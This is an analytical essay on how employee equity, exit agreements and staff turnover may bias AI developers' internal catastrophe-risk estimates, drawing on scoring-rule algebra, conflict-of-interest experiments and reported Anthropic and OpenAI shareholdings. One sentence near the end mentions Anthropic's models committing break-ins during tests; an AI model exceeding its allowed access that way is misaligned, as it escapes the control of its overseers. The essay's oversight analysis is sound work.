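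I agree with Redwood Research when the question is what a model could do. A representative sample is the right way to find out how much a model helps a typical employee. But whether it could replace a researcher, given better tools, depends on the most that anyone can get out of it. One person who has made the model do an L4's job for a week provides better evidence of that than fifteen who haven't tried. On that view, the two respondents who said in February that Opus 4.6 could already replace a colleague were potentially the most informative people in the survey, although a head count makes them outliers.

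They may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic came to believe, or their own work may have been unusually easy to automate, which is the distortion the company was trying to avoid. Asking them to clarify their views could only show what they thought. The company could instead have given them a week's worth of another team's entry-level tasks and asked them to get the model to do them.

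## How a financial stake shifts a reported probability

Even employees who know exactly how risky a model is might report a lower figure if a high one would cost them money. We can use simple algebra to calculate how much lower the figure would be and how large a penalty would deter them from lowering it.

### The best report for an expert with a stake

An expert reports a probability *p* that some event will happen. Once the outcome is known, she pays a penalty of *a*(*p* − *X*)², where *a* is a sum of money and *X* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because an expert with no other interest minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes.

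To see why, let *q* be the probability she believes. She expects to pay *a*(*p* − 1)² with probability *q* and *ap*² with probability 1 − *q*, which adds up to

*a*(*p* − *q*)² + *aq*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the same whatever she reports. The first is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*.

Now give her shares in the company whose model she is judging. A higher reported risk lowers the value of the shares, so that she loses *b* × *p* dollars. Leaving out the fixed term, her expected loss is

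*a*(*p* − *q*)² + *bp*.

This is smallest where its slope, 2*a*(*p* − *q*) + *b*, equals zero, so her best report is

*p* = *q* − *b*/(2*a*),

or zero if that comes out negative.

If *q* = 0.10, *a* = 10,000 dollars and *b* = 1,000 dollars, her best report is 0.05, half the risk she believes in. An honest report costs her 900 dollars in expected penalties and 100 in share value, while the lower one costs 925 and 50, so she gains only 25 dollars by understating the risk. A small understatement barely raises the expected penalty, but the share value she keeps grows in proportion to the understatement. Any stake therefore lowers her best report a little.

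The stake shifts an expert's report by the same amount whatever probability she believes. If she believes 0.50, she reports 0.45, which hardly matters, but if she believes 0.05 or less, she reports zero. A stake therefore distorts small probabilities the most, and estimates of catastrophe are usually small.

With a larger stake, the penalty soon becomes absurd. If *b* is 200,000 dollars, each extra percentage point of reported risk costs the expert 2,000 dollars. To hold the shift to 0.01, *a* must be 10 million dollars. An expert who honestly reported 0.10 would then owe 8.1 million dollars if the event happened. (What employees actually hold is a matter for the next section.)

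Changing the shape of the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that asks experts how likely an extreme weather event is before it decides what to spend on flood barriers. Some experts own property that the barriers would devalue, and others have ties to construction firms. No payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest reports would have produced. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' combined stake divided by the budget, much as *b*/(2*a*) does. It shrinks if the city consults more experts or lets their reports influence the decision less. Bribes are easier to deal with, because a large enough budget makes them too expensive to offer, but this doesn't work for shares an expert already owns.

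### Catastrophes rarely settle the question

All of this assumes that someone eventually observes *X* and collects the penalty. With *a* at 10,000 dollars and no catastrophe, the expert who reported 0.05 pays 25 dollars and an honest colleague who reported 0.10 pays 100. If both believe the risk is 0.10, they expect the honest colleague to pay more nine times in ten. Only the tenth case, a catastrophe, deters the lower report, which then costs 9,025 dollars while the honest report costs 8,100.

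In that case the company may also be unable to collect, because it has collapsed or people can't agree on what caused the disaster. If the company can never collect after a catastrophe, even an expert who owns no shares pays least by reporting zero. Many questions about AI risk have no deadline, so they may never resolve. If the company scores only one forecast in a hundred, *a* has to be a hundred times as large to have the same effect, which raises the 10 million dollars to a billion.

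Some methods handle questions that never resolve by paying experts according to how their answers compare with those of other experts. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no such method that works when experts have an outside stake.

For real employees, *a* has to stand for everything that discourages them from reporting a wrong number, including embarrassment in front of colleagues, legal liability and a dislike of lying. If *a* were zero, the formula implies that every shareholder would report zero risk. Anthropic's staff do sometimes raise a rating, as they did in August 2026, so something restrains them from understating risk, but nobody knows how large *a* is.

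### Staying under a line

Safety frameworks attach consequences to thresholds, and this changes the calculation. Suppose the expert loses nothing unless her report reaches a line *T*, where it costs her a fixed amount *V*, perhaps because the company has to delay a launch. If she believes the risk is below *T*, she reports it honestly. If she believes it is above, honesty costs her *V*, while a report just under the line costs her about *a*(*q* − *T*)². She prefers the second whenever

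*q* < *T* + √(*V*/*a*).

If the line is at 0.10, *V* is 1,000 dollars and *a* is 10,000 dollars, then √(*V*/*a*) is about 0.32, so everyone who believes the risk is between 0.10 and 0.42 reports a number just under 0.10. The penalty of 10 million dollars that kept the earlier shift to 0.01 is much less effective here. With *V* at 200,000 dollars, everyone who believes the risk is between 0.10 and 0.24 still reports a number just below the line.

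Economists call this pattern bunching. Across thousands of reports, it would appear as a cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Researchers have been able to measure under-reporting by banks because banks file risk estimates often. An AI developer produces only a few risk reports a year and states their conclusions in words, so its reports can't show such a cluster.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always cost the developer much. *V* was small for Opus 4.6 and the research threshold, for example. The temptation is strongest where crossing a threshold would stop a launch.

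### Paying experts to give up their stake

Boutilier (2012) points out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that decision makers often have nobody better to ask than experts who have a stake. In his example, a company asks a division head how likely it is that demand for a new product will be high, and funds development if her answer is above a threshold. She gains influence if the project goes ahead.

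Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert by an ordinary scoring rule and then deduct whatever she gains from the decision. In the threshold example, this amounts to paying *V* to any expert whose report crosses the threshold. He proves that every payment rule under which experts do best by reporting honestly has this form.

But the company needs to know *V*. If its estimate is off by up to *δ*, the remaining temptation is worth at most *δ*, and the range of beliefs that bunch below the line is √(*δ*/*a*) wide. If *V* is $200,000, the company knows it to within $20,000, and *a* is $10 million, the width falls from 0.14 to about 0.045. Boutilier (2011), the working-paper version, proves a more general limit with the same square root. A developer could value an employee's shares fairly accurately, but her career prospects and friendships at work would be much harder to value.

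These schemes also assume that whoever pays the expert wants to know the truth. An AI developer gains from the launch too, and has little reason to pay its staff for finding that a model is too dangerous. A regulator or an insurer would fit that assumption better.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and whose recommendation is always followed. If she is paid only for accuracy, she will recommend actions with predictable results. Suppose the best action leads to four equally likely outcomes and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under the standard quadratic scoring rule, she expects a score of 0.25 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

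They show that the payment rules that produce honest recommendations all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. This supports employee shareholding if the only question is what is good for shareholders. But the price of a developer's shares reflects harm to strangers only as far as the company expects to pay for it, so owning shares encourages staff to recommend the launch that is best for the company, which may not be best for everybody else.

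Their result also means that such a rule can give the expert a positive reason to be honest about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about the probability of one particular outcome, such as a catastrophe. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists workarounds that other researchers have proposed. One is to act against the advice at random now and then, so that every option has some chance of being tried. For a model that staff consider dangerous, that would mean sometimes launching it anyway. Scoring the expert on a substitute outcome that becomes known earlier is more practical.

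### When the reader knows about the bias

So far, the reader has taken the report at face value, but a reader who knows that the expert takes off 0.05 can add it back. If the expert expects this, she will take off 0.10, the reader will add that back too, and so on, until precise numbers stop carrying information.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what can survive. In their model, the expert can say anything at no cost and the reader can't check it. Suppose that the true risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible, and the expert wants the reader's estimate to be 0.05 below it. In equilibrium the expert's message reveals only which of a few ranges the risk falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

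An expert with a bias of 0.05 can send at most three distinct messages, covering 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1. A reader who hears a message assumes the middle of its range, so the three estimates are about 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93. At each border, the expert has to be indifferent between the two messages. For example, when the risk is 0.533, she would like the reader to believe 0.483, which is equally far from 0.267 and 0.700. This makes each range wider than the one above it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, but four would need a total width of at least 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

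The reassuring message is therefore the vaguest, covering more than half of the possible risk levels, while the alarming one covers about an eighth. With a bias of 0.01, the expert can send up to seven different messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the expert can't tell the reader anything useful.

Real catastrophe risks are not spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the exact ranges shouldn't be taken literally. Anthropic's "very low" still fits the pattern, because the label stayed the same while the estimated risk rose. But staff who honestly could not agree on a number would also choose a wide label, so the label alone is not evidence of strategic reporting.

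The result changes if the reader can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which experts can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose an expert can either show a test result or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, the reader would guess 0.5, so every expert whose result is below 0.5 would want to show it. Silence would then suggest a risk between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, so everyone below 0.75 would want to show theirs. This continues until only an expert whose result is 1 has no reason to show it.

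The argument works only if the reader knows that the result exists. Outsiders often don't know which tests an AI developer has run, so they may be unable to tell a company withholding a bad result from one that never ran the test. If a developer announced its tests before running them, a missing result would be much stronger evidence that the result was bad.

### Bias without calculation

Everything above assumes that the expert knows her true estimate and chooses to report a different one. But in experiments, just being assigned a role biased people who were trying to be accurate.

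Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases with no clear answer under the rules. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The first group also valued the accounts more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. The cases were hypothetical, and nobody earned more by approving. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

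In a second experiment, 112 people, mostly young adults, worked in groups of four, playing a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra 3 dollars if it came within 3 million dollars of a neutral panel's figure, which was 14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at 17.6 million dollars on average, and buyers' agents at 9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about 0.13 million, but their average was 4.2 million below the panel's figure.

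The experimenters also gave some agents a fixed fee, some a share of their client's result, and some the chance of future business. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only nine or ten agents for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence is firmer that agents on a fixed fee were biased too. In terms of the formula, their role had shifted *q* itself, which a penalty for misreporting *q* can't correct.

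The experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) is closer to AI risk assessment because the experts were estimating risk. Real court cases can't show whether being hired by one side biases experts, since lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files, using two established risk-assessment instruments. They led some of the experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

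The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average prosecution score above about 80% of the defence scores. Using a standard instrument didn't prevent the bias. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that showing the experts how their scores compared with everyone else's didn't convince them that they had a problem themselves.

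### Disclosing the conflict

Having experts declare their financial interest can make the problem worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their experiment, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When this was disclosed, the people receiving the advice didn't discount it enough. The advisers also exaggerated more, both to make up for the expected discount and because they felt freer to do so after giving fair warning.

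An invented example shows how these effects combine. An expert who believes the risk is 0.10 reports 0.05, and a trusting reader accepts it. After disclosing her shares, she reports 0.02, and the reader, now wary, doubles it to 0.04. The reader's estimate is now further from her actual belief than it was before the disclosure.

Cain and colleagues (2011) found support for both explanations of the advisers' behaviour, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments on disclosure have produced conflicting results. Feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But Cain and Banker argue that the experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A system card that mentions its writers' shares would tell readers something true and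 relevant, but not how far to adjust the risk estimate.

### From the laboratory to an AI developer

None of these experiments involved an AI developer's staff. The people valuing companies had met their clients that day and stood to win or lose a few dollars. Nobody faced punishment for fraud, as Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge, and some agents may have wanted their private valuations to match what they had already said in public. Developers' staff have reputations to protect and colleagues who can check their work, but they also have years of loyalty to the company and far more money at stake. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more, so we can't infer much about the size of the bias in a risk report from the size of the laboratory effects.

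Even the direction of the shift is uncertain. The experts who thought they worked for the prosecution overstated risk, and an employee whose job is to find dangerous behaviour may feel more loyal to that job than to the launch. A developer could test this on its own staff by giving two groups the same test logs, telling one group they came from the company's own model and the other they came from a competitor's, and comparing the ratings.

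## Shares, pay and exit agreements

How much a financial stake biases an estimate depends partly on the size of the stake. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best public figures on staff shareholdings, many employees hold shares worth millions of dollars, which gives them a reason to prefer a low risk estimate. The contracts that some staff sign when they leave can stop the public from hearing that anyone disagreed with the estimate.

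### How staff are paid

Frontier developers pay staff a salary plus equity, mainly as options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day the company grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. Both vest, meaning the employee comes to own them, in instalments over several years. The first instalment vests on a date called the cliff, and anyone who leaves before then gets no equity. Anthropic's cliff comes after six months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. OpenAI also had a six-month cliff but told staff in late 2025 that it would remove it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*.

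Old options can be worth far more than their exercise price. The ones Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30 a share, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. A hypothetical employee with 100,000 of them would pay $130,000 for shares worth $8.3 million at Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price.

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff can usually sell their shares only in a tender offer, where investors or the company itself buy them at a set price. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way, an average of $11 million each. Around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. In August 2026 OpenAI used its own money to buy back about $7 billion more, at a valuation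 of $852 billion, according to Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*.

The company sets the terms of these sales. OpenAI required two years' service to take part in its 2025 sale. Anthropic's 2025 buyback had the same requirement and capped each seller at a fifth of their shares or $2 million's worth, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

### What staff hold

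At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had unexercised options outstanding on 1.77 billion shares, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) calculated that these are worth $232.5 billion at the listing price of $83, an average of nearly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

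Much of this doesn't belong to the employees yet. None of the restricted stock units had vested by the day of the listing, and about $73 billion of the $119 billion gain on the options had vested by the end of September. If the same proportion applies at $83, the vested part comes to about $16 million per employee after exercise costs. An average employee would forfeit the remaining $26 million or so by leaving or losing her job. These figures are rough because some option holders have already left and some staff own shares bought with earlier options.

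The earliest hires also raise the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The median holding would then be a little more than $10 million, since 2,800 is slightly over half the workforce. VCCircle reports that Reuters could not verify Hill's model. The research firm Sacra counted only vested equity and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million.

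OpenAI is still private and discloses less. Its stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, but that is one year's pay, not an employee's total holding. The $11 million average from the October sale covers only people who had worked there long enough to qualify and chose to sell. Greg Brockman, the company's president, disclosed in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

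If the share price falls by 2%, an employee with $10 million in shares loses $200,000, the sum in the earlier threshold example. One person's estimate will rarely move the share price, but a finding that delays a major launch might.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The company sold 956 million shares and existing holders sold about 24 million, according to its announcement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The sellers included the seven founders, who sold more than 23 million shares, a little over 1% of what they own. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An employee whose shares were worth $10 million at the listing price gained $1.7 million that day.

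After most listings, a lock-up stops insiders from selling for three to six months. Anthropic staggered its lock-up instead. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results early in 2027. The founders must generally wait up to a year, although they can sell up to 29% after about six months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

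Once staff have had those two opportunities, most of them will need a written trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the rule could also make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. That would help risk assessment if more employees then heard about bad test results.

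But the rule also keeps an evaluator invested in the company while she works. If she finds something alarming, she can't sell her shares before the public learns about it. That's fair to the people who would have bought them, but it means she bears the full drop in their value that her finding causes.

Before the listing, a worrying risk report could affect staff wealth only at the next funding round or tender offer. Now the share price can move within minutes, and an employee who drafts a report shortly before the annual results knows she can soon sell a third of her holdings. But investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements, which gives its staff a new reason not to understate a risk.

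On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). The promise will make giving in to that pressure more embarrassing, but it doesn't change anyone's shareholding.

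### Equity among safety staff

Safety staff appear to receive equity on the same terms as their colleagues. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all advertised safety roles with equity, and no major developer appears to pay its risk evaluators differently from other staff.

At Anthropic, some of the largest stakes belong to people with authority over risk conclusions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) estimates that, at the listing price, Amodei has $19.8 billion, chief science officer Jared Kaplan has $19.9 billion, and Chris Olah, who leads the research into how models work internally, has $20 billion. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer, succeeding another founder, Sam McCandlish, who also has about $20 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would cost Kaplan about $200 million.

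The founders are not necessarily the most biased. Someone with $20 billion can lose $200 million without any change to his daily life, while a recent hire who loses far less might no longer have the deposit for a house. The earlier algebra assumed that every dollar matters equally to the expert, which is unlikely across such a wide range of wealth.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in early September 2026, after four months at the company. His first shares would have vested two months later, close to the date of the listing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he moved to safety research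 only a week before he resigned.

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He was objecting to the race to build more powerful systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of how worried an informed employee can be, but not that anyone at Anthropic had skewed a risk estimate.

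Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. In November, Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether they undermined his credibility. He replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". He has not disclosed how much the shares are worth, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. His OpenAI shares are an odd reason to doubt his warnings about OpenAI, since he would lose money if the public acted on them. They would be a better reason to doubt a warning about Anthropic, because a shareholder in one company may gain from exaggerating the dangers of its rival.

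His remark about "juicing up" the valuation reflects another common suspicion, that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Neither was talking about a particular Anthropic model. Warnings about AI in general seem to cost shareholders little, since Anthropic's share price rose on its first day of trading ten weeks later. A finding that the next model is too dangerous to sell would probably cost them much more.

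### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Since 2024 some people concerned with AI safety have argued that developers should pay risk evaluators entirely in cash. Evaluators who hold shares will probably lose money if their warnings lead the company to stop building or releasing models. Paying them the same amount in cash would avoid this.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, responded with the strongest objection he knew of, which is that a warning is more believable if evaluators own as much equity as their colleagues, because giving it costs them money. Colleagues may also accept a costly decision more readily from people they regard as ordinary members of the company who share the loss. Greenblatt did not endorse this objection and concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash. He thought a key question was whether evaluators are failing to raise the alarm or companies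 are failing to respond to it.

The argument holds for warnings but not for reassurances. The expert in the earlier example loses $200,000 if she reports a risk at or above 0.10, and she reports such a risk only when she believes it is above 0.24. Readers therefore learn more from her warning than from that of a colleague paid in cash, who would speak up at 0.10. But if she reports a risk below 0.10, readers learn only that she believes it is below 0.24. Developers' published estimates are nearly all reassurances, so equity weakens the statements that readers most need to trust.

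Another participant in the discussion replied that a company shouldn't need its evaluators to make a sacrifice before believing them, because it should have decided in advance what to do at each level of risk. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect companies to work that way. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 partly supports his expectation, because it had no pass mark.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to paying risk evaluators in cash instead of stock. If OpenAI had 100 evaluators and each year replaced $1.5 million of stock for each of them with cash, it would pay $150 million a year, about 2% of what it spent buying back shares in August 2026.

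Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. If only the team that ran the tests on Opus 4.6 had been paid in cash, most of the survey respondents and both final decision-makers would still have had a financial stake in the rating. Staff might also hesitate to join a team that gives up equity. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion at its 2025 buyback to about $1.5 trillion at the listing, so evaluators paid in cash over that period would have ended up far poorer than their colleagues.

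### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models, has publicly explained his plan to accept equity. He thinks owning shares creates a real conflict of interest. It could bias his beliefs about safety, and even if those beliefs were accurate, the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best one for the world. Refusing the equity would remove much of the problem, although he notes that an employee with only a salary may also keep quiet to protect it. Refusing would also show outsiders that he did not have this particular bias, but he is more concerned about whether he is actually biased.

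In favor of accepting the equity, he considered the size of the sum. He could donate a lot of it, and he is open about wanting some for himself, for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He provisionally planned to accept the equity, keep thinking about it, and sell it or give it up if his influence or the situation changed. In the meantime, he wants to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

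The plan's weakness is that he has to notice when to change course. If the shares have already affected his judgement, he may not notice, and giving them up will cost him more as the company succeeds.

Another Anthropic employee with equity has argued that it hardly affects their decisions. They don't notice it influencing them when they push for safety measures that would cost the company money, and they think their social circle and secure, high-status job bias them far more. The company-valuation experiment partly supports this view, because even agents on a fixed fee were biased. But the agents greatly underestimated their bias, so an employee's sense that money doesn't affect them is weak evidence.

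### Which remedies remove the stake

An evaluator who owns $10 million of vested shares would lose $500,000 by reporting a finding that lowered the share price by 5%.

If the company had paid her only in cash, an alarming finding would cost her nothing, although she would still depend on the company for her salary and promotion. Selling all her shares would have the same effect, but she may not be able to sell them in time. Under Anthropic's rules, she could sell 45% by early 2027. She would still hold $5.5 million in shares and lose $275,000. New shares would also keep vesting, so she would have to keep selling. If she put the proceeds into other AI companies, or into funds that hold a lot of them, a finding that alarmed the whole industry would still cost her money.

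If she has pledged half of her shares to charity, she loses only $250,000 and the charities lose the other $250,000. Anthropic's matching scheme can increase the total stake. According to Mint, employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three times as much. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one to one. If the match rises and falls with the value of the shares, her $5 million pledge is worth $20 million to the charities, and the 5% fall costs them $1 million. If she values the charities' money as much as her own, her finding costs her the equivalent of $1.25 million, two and a half times as much as without the pledge.

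This matters most for the people with the largest stakes. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. For Kaplan, that would leave about $4 billion and send $16 billion to causes he presumably believes in. The pledge makes greed a less plausible motive, but it gives him an unselfish reason to want the share price to stay high. Some OpenAI employees have put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that commit money to charity. The charities still have an interest in the share price until the fund sells the shares.

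A company that wants to save cash could instead promise a fixed sum, such as $500,000 a year, and pay it in however many shares that sum buys on the day they vest. If the price falls before then, the evaluator gets more shares and loses nothing. If she sells them the same day, the award is almost as good as cash, though it could become worthless if the company failed.

Delaying an award of shares doesn't remove an evaluator's financial stake, since she still gains if the share price rises before she can sell. A delayed payment of a fixed sum is more useful, because the company can withhold it if her estimate turns out to have been badly wrong. Incidents like the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests might reveal such a mistake long before a catastrophe does.

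### Exit agreements

None of these remedies affects what staff can say after they leave. Suppose ten employees work on a risk rating and three think it is too low. If those three resign and sign agreements not to criticise the company, the rating will appear undisputed to the public, even if none of the ten owned shares. Without the agreements, the public would hear the objections, but owning shares might still have influenced the other seven.

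In the best-known case, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, even though he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI has since changed its terms.

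The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from tender offers. About a week after her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual, and removing those terms from its standard exit paperwork.

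In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and protection for people who go public after other channels have failed.

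In July, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards.

The same month, McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and that this conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had been removing the clauses since June and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. Because the clauses were part of severance deals, they were milder than a threat to take away equity that people had already earned.

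In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. Anthropic can revise the policy, and has reworded other parts of it, so the promise is weaker than a term in a signed contract. OpenAI's commitment is its 2024 statement about its exit paperwork. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made comparable public promises. None of the five appears to publish its agreements, so for 2025 and 2026 outsiders rely on the companies' descriptions and on what happens to people who speak out.

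Coxon's experience is encouraging. His post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Mills, and he still held his OpenAI shares two months later. But retaliation against someone so prominent would have been a scandal, and a less visible critic might have more to fear. OpenAI also still sets the terms on which former employees can sell shares in its tender offers. If it goes public, it will lose much of that power, because holders of ordinary listed shares can sell without the company's permission once the lock-up ends.

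Former employees usually remain bound by confidentiality even without a non-disparagement agreement. They can say they think the risk is high, but they can't publish the test results that convinced them. Coxon's public warnings consisted of opinions and general descriptions, which readers can't compare with the ratings in Anthropic's risk reports.

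## Who joins, who stays and who leaves

When a worried employee resigns, the next staff survey has one fewer worried respondent. A developer's average risk estimate can therefore fall even if nobody owns shares, signs an exit agreement or deliberately understates the risk.

### How an average falls when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a developer has 100 staff. Half put the risk from its models at 5% and half at 20%, so the average estimate is 12.5%. Each year 10% of the less worried group and 30% of the more worried group leave, and the company hires nobody.

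| | Staff at 5% | Staff at 20% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 12.5% |
| After one year | 45 | 35 | 11.6% |
| After two years | 40.5 | 24.5 | 10.7% |
| After three years | 36.5 | 17.2 | 9.8% |

In general, the average after *t* years is

(5 × 0.9^*t* + 20 × 0.7^*t*) / (0.9^*t* + 0.7^*t*).

Everyone who still works there believes what they believed at the start. The average moves only because the two groups leave at different rates. If both left at 30% a year, the company would shrink faster and the average would stay at 12.5%. So outsiders couldn't tell from an overall retention rate whether this was happening. They would need separate departure rates for worried and unworried staff, and no developer appears to publish those.

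The median would fall much faster than the average. After one year the calmer group is the majority, so the median answer is already 5%.

Hiring slows the fall but doesn't stop it. If the company replaces everyone who leaves and hires equally from both groups, the number of worried staff drops from 50 to about 38 in three years and eventually settles at 25, where the average estimate is 8.75%. The company ends up with three calm employees for every worried one because calm employees stay for ten years on average and worried ones for about three and a third.

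The lower average may be more accurate. If the true risk is 5%, the departures have brought the company's average closer to it. But the average would have fallen in the same way if the true risk were 20%.

A developer could correct for this by asking everyone who leaves for a final estimate. In the example, about 33 of the 46 leavers thought the risk was 20%, and counting all the leavers brings the average back to 12.5%. Surveying the same people each time would also help. Outsiders can't tell how many people answered both of Anthropic's 2026 surveys.

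### Whom a safety-focused company hires

When a company grows fast, new hires affect the staff's average estimate more than leavers do. Anthropic had roughly 1,000 employees in November 2024 and about 5,300 when it filed to go public, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Even if nobody had left, about four in five of the 5,300 would have joined in less than two years. When mellogood left in mid-2026 after two years, they had been there longer than 86.5% of the full-time staff, according to their *Saying Goodbye*.

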